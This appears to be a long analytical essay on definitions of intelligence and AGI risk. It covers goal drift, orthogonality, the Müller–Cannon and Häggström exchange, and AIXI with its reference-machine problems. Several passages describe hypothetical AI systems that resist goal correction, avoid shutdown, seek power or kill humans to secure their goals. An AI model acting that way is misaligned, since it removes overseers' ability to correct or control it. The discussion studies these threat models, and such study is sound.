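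By then Wang's machine is keeping bees for its own sake, so beekeeping has become a final goal. A reader of the dialogue noted that Wang separated goals by their history, while Muehlhauser separated them by their purpose. When a machine is first switched on, the goals it starts with are the same as the goals it pursues for their own sake, but Wang argues that the two can differ later.

Bostrom's argument applies to whatever final goals an agent has now, whether or not its builders gave it those goals. A machine that has come to value bees for their own sake has a reason to stop the grower from removing that goal, just as it once had a reason to protect its interest in tomatoes. The two arguments are compatible, and together they suggest a machine whose goals drift while it learns and which then resists correction, a worse outcome than either man described.

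### What the two definitions leave out

AIKR alone does not imply that goals drift in this way. A machine may lack the resources to record the origin of every goal, but it could keep one original goal in memory and occasionally check its largest projects against it. The greenhouse computer might check every Sunday whether its five most resource-intensive activities still help the tomatoes. With incomplete knowledge it would sometimes get the answer wrong, so Wang is right that nobody could guarantee its behaviour. But if it wrongly believed that bees help tomatoes, its goal would still be to grow tomatoes. Wang considered a stricter design, which adopts a derived goal only if it can *prove* that the goal is consistent with the original ones, and dismissed it as a conventional computer without intelligence. His objection doesn't apply to a machine that makes occasional, fallible checks.

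Muehlhauser's definition doesn't imply his conclusion either. It measures how efficiently a system satisfies its preferences, and a system whose preferences changed every spring could score well every year. For goal protection to follow, the system's final goal has to concern the future. The system also has to foresee that a change of goal would affect that future, and it must be able to prevent the change at an acceptable cost. Competence in virtually all domains makes the foresight likely, but it doesn't determine whether the goal is about the future at all. (Proofs about goal preservation need conditions of this kind too.)

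Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. It may want to show potential partners that it will keep its promises, or others may care what its goals are, or it may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. His last case concerns memory. If storing or processing part of a utility function costs too much compared with the chance that this part will ever matter, the agent has a reason to delete it. Put roughly, it should delete the part when

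$$c > p\,v,$$

where $c$ is the cost, $p$ the chance that this part will make a difference to a decision, and $v$ how much would then be at stake. A greenhouse computer in Crete might delete whatever its utility function says about heavy snow.

Under AIKR, memory is always scarce, so even an agent of Bostrom's kind would be under constant pressure to simplify its final goals. It would still behave differently from Wang's NARS, because it would choose to delete the parts it expects to matter least, whereas NARS forgets why it adopted a goal without deciding to.

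### Is a broader definition better?

When Wang complained that the case for danger assumed a kind of AGI that would never be built, Muehlhauser replied that his own notion of AGI included Wang's as a special case. He thought one could adopt Wang's definition and "get the same result".

He would be right if he had shown that *every* AGI in the broader sense protects its final goals. But the broader the definition, the more kinds of machine such a proof has to cover, and a machine with drifting goals might be an exception. He claimed only that a "very broad range" of systems would develop the same instrumental goals. Wang's systems might fall outside that range, so the claim doesn't show that they would protect their final goals.

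Wang answered that a broad notion may cover too many different approaches to support any non-trivial conclusion. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which would need unlimited computation. It doesn't satisfy AIKR, so Wang did not count it as intelligent. He thought most of what Muehlhauser said about such systems was barely relevant to NARS.

That is a reasonable warning about moving results from one design to another, but refusing to call a system "intelligent" doesn't make it harmless. AIXI is also a weaker example for Wang than it seems, because Muehlhauser's definition requires efficient use of resources, and AIXI, which uses infinite computation, would score badly on that definition too. Muehlhauser had included "AIXI-like" systems only if somebody managed to implement or approximate them. Any approximation would have to run on limited hardware, which brings it closer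 to Wang's conditions than either man acknowledged.

Some important conclusions hold under both definitions. Wang said designers can give an intelligent system any initial goals, and he called intelligence "morally neutral". Muehlhauser also thought that intelligence would not supply good goals. He said Friendly AI might be incoherent and looked impossible at the time, and Wang thought no one could guarantee it. So both definitions lead to the view that builders can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine friendly, though they lead to different advice about what to do instead.

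Readers disagreed about Wang's advice. One thought he might well be right about education but found this alarming, because people often raise children badly, and children at least have familiar drives and physical limits. If an AGI is like a child, this reader argued, that is a reason to build AGIs more slowly. Another replied that developers could watch an AGI's thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well and raise them in a virtual world. A third pointed out that no upbringing can make humans as self-sacrificing as worker ants. The effect of education depends on the learner's design, so even on Wang's view someone has to get part of that design right first.

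### Can a machine of any intelligence have any goal?

Wang's remark that designers can implant any goals is close to what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to the thesis, a brilliant agent could want only to count grains of sand.

Bostrom says "more or less" because a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice, and it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely.

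Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. He prefers the word to "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he notes that the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

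Wang's definition is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, cites Wang in suggesting that a better term than "intelligence" might be "efficiency", or the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Wang disagreed with Muehlhauser about whether a machine would *keep* its goal, which the thesis barely addresses.

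### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the thesis as one premise in their reconstruction of the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might end the human species.

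They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use different notions of intelligence. In premise 1, intelligence has to mean *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, only more of it. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence fits this reading, since it requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In premise 2, it has to mean *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given end. If this is right, the argument fails because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, as "light" does in this argument: light suitcases are easy to carry, and this white suitcase is light, so it is easy to carry.

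Müller and Cannon argue that even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, premise 2 is true only of the instrumental part of a superintelligent machine's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals. They therefore test whether a single notion of intelligence can work in both premises.

If both premises refer to general intelligence, they find premise 2 hard to believe. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeds humans in every domain should be able to do the same, and a defender of orthogonality has to explain why it wouldn't.

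If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the difficulty moves to premise 1. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human without threatening anyone, because they consider nothing except the game. Steve Omohundro described a chess machine that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help it to win. To reach that conclusion, it has to look beyond the "frame" of the game, the range of things it treats as relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Only the general's kind of intelligence seems broad enough to be an existential risk. But Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine that can widen its frame that far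 should stop short of considering whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. The standard argument assumes the program can work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the argument also seems to assume the program can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They don't conclude that AI is safe, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

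### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and he saw no reason to treat moral reasoning as an exception.

He pointed out that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to *consider* the thought, or to *conclude that it is true*. A superintelligent Go machine can consider anything that humans can, but it won't necessarily accept every claim it considers, since intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

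Müller and Cannon list the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means the number of games the machine wins, this is false, because that number is held equal. If utility means pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings, the machine may well conclude that the killing would lower the total, but it would carry on anyway because its goal is to win games.

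The same goes for reflection. To decide whether to change its goal, a machine needs some standard for comparing goals. A machine that wants paperclips will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and the goal it already has will usually come out best. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers a permanent heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips in return. By its own standard, the paperclip machine should accept and rewrite its goal, but Häggström notes that it might refuse if it followed a decision theory designed to resist blackmail. Predicting whether a machine will keep its goal may therefore require knowing its decision rule as well as its goal and level of intelligence.

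The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

This answer could be given for any change of goal. One could say that the greenhouse computer that drifts from tomatoes to bees always had the final goal "grow tomatoes until experience leads elsewhere". Final goals would then never change, under Wang's definition or any other, but only because the label "final" would be applied afterwards. Nobody could use the claim to predict the computer's goal next year. Häggström admitted that his reasoning was slightly circular, since it assumed that stable final goals are possible.

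Häggström also named the condition under which his defence would fail, the "Moral Realism Tall Order": there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would exclude a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom had tried to protect the thesis against this possibility by suggesting that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be superb at instrumental reasoning yet lack a faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully.

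Müller and Cannon's charge is strongest against that last suggestion. If a machine can't grasp something that humans can, it is hard to say that it greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains, unless "virtually" allows ethics as an exception. The suggestion about overriding desires avoids this problem, because such a machine understands everything and still does something else.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, treats a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine learns and reflects. The point can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on what morality prescribes if the Tall Order holds. Between these extremes, there might be a handful of resting places, and the builders would need to start the machine near a good one. The goal might also never settle. This picture also accommodates Wang's book, which allows for a case between settling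 and never settling. A system may eventually form a fairly stable set of long-term goals that works like a personality, though nobody can infer that set from its original goals.

### The readers' objections

Cannon shared the paper on the LessWrong forum and asked readers to look for mistakes. Several objected that it misread the orthogonality thesis. The paper took the thesis to imply that a machine *cannot consider* whether a world with much pleasure is better than one with much pain. They said the thesis makes no claim about what an agent can consider, only about what might move it to act. They were right about this, since Bostrom's formulation mentions only levels of intelligence and final goals.

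One reader asked what a human would do in the Go machine's position. In this reader's example, you wake up in a simulation whose other inhabitants are unconscious puppets, while all the real people are locked away. You are playing White in a game of Go. If White wins, the real people go free, and if Black wins, they are tortured for ever. You would bribe your opponent, avoid being switched off and acquire any power that might help, and you wouldn't care whether winning by superior play was more honourable. You would still have all your general intelligence. The example changes a person's beliefs instead of their values, but it shows that the Go machine's pattern of thought isn't a sign of a limited mind.

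Another reader offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computation, as an example of a broadly capable agent with a fixed goal. The reply was that it didn't count, because such a system has no way to reason about its goal. That reply makes the ability to question one's own goals part of the definition of "general intelligence". If general intelligence requires this ability, Müller and Cannon's doubts about orthogonality look much stronger. But a machine without it might still outwit people in business, war and engineering.

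### One definition for both premises

Both premises can be plausible under a single definition, in which intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end across virtually all domains, including the ability to follow moral arguments and predict where they lead. A greenhouse computer that was highly intelligent in this sense could reason about things beyond the greenhouse, such as the power company, because electricity affects the tomatoes. It might become very hard to control. It could also write a good essay on whether growing tomatoes is worth the effort, but the definition doesn't imply that the essay would change its plans. So Premise 2, as a claim about what is possible, is true of such machines unless something like the Tall Order holds.

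A definition could instead require responsiveness to moral reasons. Premise 2 would then be false, because an intelligent machine could not have just any goal. But premise 1 would apply only to morally responsive machines. Developers might first build an equally capable machine without this trait, and excluding it from the definition would not make it easier to control.

The argument still has a gap with a single definition in place. Premise 2 says that a superintelligent machine *could* have dangerous goals, whereas the size of the risk depends on how probable such goals are:

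$$P(\text{uncontrolled and dangerous}) = P(\text{uncontrolled}) \times P(\text{dangerous goals} \mid \text{uncontrolled}).$$

If the first factor were 0.3, the product could be anything from almost zero to 0.3, and the orthogonality thesis alone would not narrow the range. Häggström accepts a weak conclusion here because he counts any probability above zero as a risk. But his own estimate of the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is roughly 10%.

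In the discussion with readers, the authors offered a tighter version of the argument. One premise is that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is both out of control *and* able to have any goals. A further premise is that such a prospect amounts to existential risk. This version is valid, but "able to have any goals" describes only what is possible, so the further premise assumes the whole step from possible goals to likely ones. Supporting that step requires an account of how builders will give a machine its goals and how often they will fail. Sotala's premises about mislearned concepts were an attempt at this, and they depend on how a machine learns, which none of these definitions of intelligence specifies.

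## What does a fully formal definition of intelligence look like?

The most developed formal definition of intelligence is an equation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically. The resulting measure, *universal intelligence*, assigns every agent a number without referring to any human trait. It comes close to what the commenter of 2012 wanted from an opening chapter, a statement exact enough to build on, but nobody can deduce from it what goals a high-scoring machine would have.

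### The loop

The framework is the one from the greenhouse, with the turns written down. In each cycle the environment sends the agent an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action $a$. This produces a history:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1\; o_2 r_2 a_2\; o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on how either works inside. The agent could be a neural network, a program that prints the digits of some number regardless of its input, or a person pressing keys.

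Legg and Hutter give a coin game as an example. In each round the game tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. If the coins are fair, "one head" is right half the time and the other two guesses are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

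The equation includes a reward because the agent needs some way to learn what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language. The equation instead uses reward the way animal trainers use food. Every agent then has the same goal in the narrow sense of accumulating reward, but in a broader sense the goal varies because each environment rewards different things.

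The next step is to score an agent in a single environment. Simply adding up rewards raises a question of timing. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but somebody then has to choose the discount rate, and the choice decides which agent is better. Legg and Hutter avoided it by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then the expected total:

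$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1.$$

Each environment has its own time preference, because it can give only a limited total reward and it determines when that reward is given.

### How much each environment counts

The "wide range of environments" becomes the set $E$ of all *computable* environments, those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A computable environment can still behave randomly, as the coin game does. The definition loses little by excluding uncomputable environments, because nobody could run a test in them and most would have no pattern for an agent to learn.

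The set is still infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. The definition gives simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, but it gives 58 for $k = 5$, which no examiner would accept.

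Simplicity needs a measure too. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$ is the length in bits, $\ell(p)$, of the shortest program $p$ that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is the *reference machine*, a universal computer that somebody has picked to run the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because there are far too few short programs to cover all the strings of that length. An environment also has a complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves its weight, so an environment of complexity $K(\mu)$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of the agent's values:

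$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment, chess, and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because many simple environments have a pattern it can pick up. It fails in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", since it doesn't remember its own last move. An agent with a longer memory succeeds there, but may still fail on a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns more. An agent that looks two steps ahead makes the climb because it can foresee the larger reward for sliding down.

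### The agent with the highest score

The policy that maximises $\Upsilon$ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI begins by giving every computable environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its probability. After each observation it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then works out the expected total reward for every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. If $\xi$ stands for the weighted mixture of all the environments, then $\Upsilon(\pi) = V^\pi_\xi$, so the measure scores an agent by how well it does in the mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy that does best in the mixture:

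$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi .$$

AIXI therefore ranks first by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, explains that other agents can earn more reward than AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights.

A game from Legg and Hutter illustrates the difference. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and pockets it if the player says "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. The measure still ranks the sensible player higher, because environments with such a twist take longer to describe and therefore count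 for less.

No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on $K$, which is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program that prints a string would mean trying all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. Even with a list of all the values of $K$, averaging over every possible future would be infeasible in practice. AIXI-tl, the limited version that a reader offered to Müller and Cannon, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls it completely infeasible too. With $l$ at 1,000 bits, there are more than $10^{301}$ programs to search.

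An uncomputable definition can still be a good one. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter use this comparison to argue for defining the ideal first and approximating it later. A practical test might run the agent in randomly generated environments and weight the results, replacing $K$ with a computable substitute that also counts running time. A computer can get ever closer to the true score but can't calculate it exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

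### Two agents change places

The dependence of $K$ on the reference machine matters more for arguments about AGI than its uncomputability. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, while Agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two.

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | $K$ on machine 1 | Weight on machine 1 | $K$ on machine 2 | Weight on machine 2 |
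|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.004 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.031 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.031 |
| **Score of A** | | | | **0.125** | | **0.004** |
| **Score of B** | | | | **0.035** | | **0.156** |

A is more than three times as intelligent as B on machine 1, but B is forty times as intelligent as A on machine 2. The agents are the same in both cases, and both machines can run every program. The machines differ only in which programs happen to be short, much as one programming language has a built-in command for something that takes a page of code in another.

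One machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any Kolmogorov complexity. This hardly matters for very long strings, but in the equation for $\Upsilon$ the complexity is an exponent. In the table, the first environment becomes 5 bits more complex, so its weight falls by a factor of 32. If the translators take $c$ bits in one direction and $d$ bits in the other, their lengths alone guarantee that A stays ahead only when A's score is more than $2^{c+d}$ times B's. With two 20-bit translators, A's score would have to be about a trillion times B's for that guarantee.

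Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that earned the full reward in all three environments would rank first on either machine. But no agent earns the full reward in every computable environment, because some environments punish the same actions that others reward.

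Critics had cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem against the definition. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well when averaged over all problems with equal weights. Legg and Hutter correctly answered that their weights aren't equal, but this means that the ranking depends on the weights, and so on the choice of machine.

### How bad can a reference machine be?

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how far the problem goes and called their results "entirely negative". They use discounted rewards, scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. Their simplest construction is an environment that gives reward 0 for ever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and reward 1 for ever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.99. AIXI, which still uses its old machine,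 scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

This rigs the test, but a bad machine can also ruin AIXI itself. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "keep the vents shut", and imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. Now choose a machine whose mixture is

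$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate starting point for AIXI. While AIXI keeps the vents shut, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same observations, and its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it opened a vent, it would expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. It will therefore follow the policy for as long as the policy promises more than $\varepsilon$.

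With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, AIXI is about 95% sure that opening a vent leads to hell, and it expects no more than 0.048 from trying. If it expects 0.1 from keeping the vents shut, it keeps them shut. Opening them might actually be worth 0.9, but AIXI never finds out, because it would have to open a vent to get the evidence that could correct it. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and Leike and Hutter call one like this a *dogmatic prior*.

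Requiring short translators would not exclude such machines. Ordinary programs need at most 5 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Translating in the other direction takes more, since the translator has to include a description of $\pi$, but "keep the vents shut" has a short description. A limit on translator length also requires choosing a machine on which to measure it, so the choice of machine remains arbitrary. In 2010, Markus Müller instead supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine, but no stable set of shares exists.

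Two consequences are especially awkward for a measure of intelligence. For any machine used in the test, some version of AIXI built on another machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

AIXI's behavior depends on the machine that defines its prior, which limits what anyone can infer from it about AGI. Somebody who says that the most intelligent possible agent would seize power has to name that machine, because some versions of AIXI would sit in a greenhouse with the vents shut instead. Leike and Hutter reasonably call the machines behind those versions unnatural, but then the definition of intelligence has to include the word "natural", which nobody in this literature has defined precisely.

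### Exploration as a repair

AIXI gets stuck because it doesn't explore enough, so the main proposal is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and recommends additions such as Thompson sampling. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Sooner or later the agent will pick the hypothesis it gives a 5% chance and open a vent.

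Leike and Hutter had already discussed a similar agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine supplies the prior. They were not sure that this was a good standard, because BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap. If the computer burns down the greenhouse and can never earn reward again, all its later actions are equally good, so it counts as behaving optimally.

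Exploration also fixes the agent without changing the measure. A and B in the table would still swap ranks on the second machine, however much they explored.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights given to those environments. If this is right, the weights amount to somebody's view of which environments matter. One could then acknowledge this and let the assessor choose the weights.

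### Goertzel lets the assessor choose

The definition that Goertzel gives does so. It makes his earlier phrase about complex goals in complex environments precise, and it separates the goals from the environments. A goal $g$ is a function that turns a history into rewards. The assessor supplies a distribution $\nu(\mu)$ over environments and a second distribution $\gamma(g,\mu)$, which specifies how much each goal matters in each environment. (This $\nu$ has nothing to do with the environment that leads to hell.) The *pragmatic general intelligence* of a policy is

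$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is the expected reward for goal $g$ over the period $T$, and $\tau$ is 1 if the length of that period makes sense for the goal and 0 otherwise. Nobody should judge a tomato grower after an afternoon. With this formula one can keep the greenhouse fixed and compare how a computer does with tomatoes and with orchids. In the universal measure, those would be two separate environments.

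The drawback of defining intelligence relative to a list of goals is that an agent no longer has a single score. A computer can score high on a list of horticultural goals and low on a list of legal ones. Given the trouble with reference machines, this is arguably more transparent, because it makes explicit the choice that was hidden in $U$.

Goertzel's other addition is resource use. Legg and Hutter quote Wang's definition, which requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), and say that including resource limits in the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If limits are a basic fact of physics, every real agent has them, so the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They add that a rat with human problem-solving ability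 wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

This is fairly persuasive as an account of how people use the word "intelligence", but it is less helpful for predicting what a machine will do. If every real agent has limits, a conclusion that holds only for an agent without limits doesn't apply to any real agent. For example, goal drift in Wang's NARS comes partly from a lack of memory and time, so reasoning about AIXI would not reveal it.

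The *efficient* version of pragmatic general intelligence divides achievement by the resources used, $Q$, much as Muehlhauser's definition did. (The full formula averages over $Q$, since usage may vary.) Suppose one greenhouse computer achieves 0.9 with 10 units of computation and another achieves 0.6 with 2. The first scores 0.09 and the second 0.3. But a device that only follows the rule "open the vents above 28 degrees" might achieve 0.05 with 0.1 units, which gives it the highest score, 0.5. Division can therefore rank a nearly useless device first because it uses so little computation. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this by treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against achievement.

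He also defines *intellectual breadth*, which uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's efficiency is spread over different contexts. An agent that is competent in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent that is equally competent in four has 2 bits. An agent that is equally bad in all four also has 2 bits, so breadth doesn't measure how capable a system is.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) presents another competing definition, which scores how efficiently a system acquires new skills and treats the skills themselves as mere output. It ties every measurement to a stated scope and presents its formalism as one of many that may be valid in different contexts.

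### What a high score leaves open

Universal intelligence specifies what the agent and environment exchange, which environments count, and what success means, but it leaves the agent's goal to the environment. The set of environments $E$ includes a greenhouse that gives reward for ripe tomatoes and another that gives reward for withered ones. An agent with a very high score must do well in most of the simpler environments, and if these two are among them, it will learn to grow plants in one and kill them in the other. To that extent, the orthogonality thesis is built into the definition, so the definition can't serve as evidence for it. Someone who thought that intelligence brings good goals with it would say the equation left out part of intelligence.

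The measure depends only on an agent's behaviour, so a high score does not show that the agent wants reward. AIXI does want it, because its formula selects actions to maximise expected reward. But a person choosing the actions could also earn an excellent score because someone was paying her by the hour.

The gap is clearest where the reward never varies. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, as it is in an environment that never gives any reward, so two agents with identical scores could behave in opposite ways. The greenhouse computer enters this kind of environment when the grower unplugs the scale under the picking crate, and so does a system that developers train with rewards and then deploy without them. People who ask about a system's goals want to know what it will do in these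 situations.

Legg and Hutter concede that placing the reward in the environment is a simplification. The universe does not assign rewards to particular agents, and a person who touches something hot produces the pain internally. They write that a more accurate framework would add a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They kept the simpler framework because it was enough for measuring intelligence, and because an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum.

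### Utility in place of reward

Recent work gives AIXI a goal of its own. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to a whole history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent then follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}[\,u(h)\,].$$

The sum of discounted rewards is one possible $u$. Another comes from Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents, which value surprise and so explore for its own sake. Wyeth and Hutter want a theory in which users can specify the goal, partly for safety, because there is an argument that AIXI would seek power to secure its reward, even at its creators' expense and whatever rewards they chose. Replacing rewards with a general $u$ hasn't become standard, and *From AGI to ASI* still describes an AIXI that receives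 rewards and has to work out what earns them.

For some choices of $u$, no best policy exists. Suppose a button gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it at step $t$, and later rewards count as much as early ones. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future barely affect its value. They prove that a best policy then always exists.

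This moves the goal out of the environment and into the agent, where people debating unfriendly AI had always placed it. The designer still has to specify $u$, because the theory doesn't supply a goal, and $u$ can refer only to the agent's actions and perceptions. A grower who wants tomatoes has to describe them as patterns in camera images, which brings back Sotala's difficulty with concepts.

The definition also involves a choice that matters for self-preservation. Some of the programs that AIXI treats as possible worlds stop producing observations, and no algorithm can exclude all of them. AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next therefore add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, after which there is no more reward, or as ignorance about what comes next, and have the agent assume the worst.

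Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the two readings come apart. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The discount is $2^{-t}$ at step $t$. Always choosing action 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. If the end means death, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

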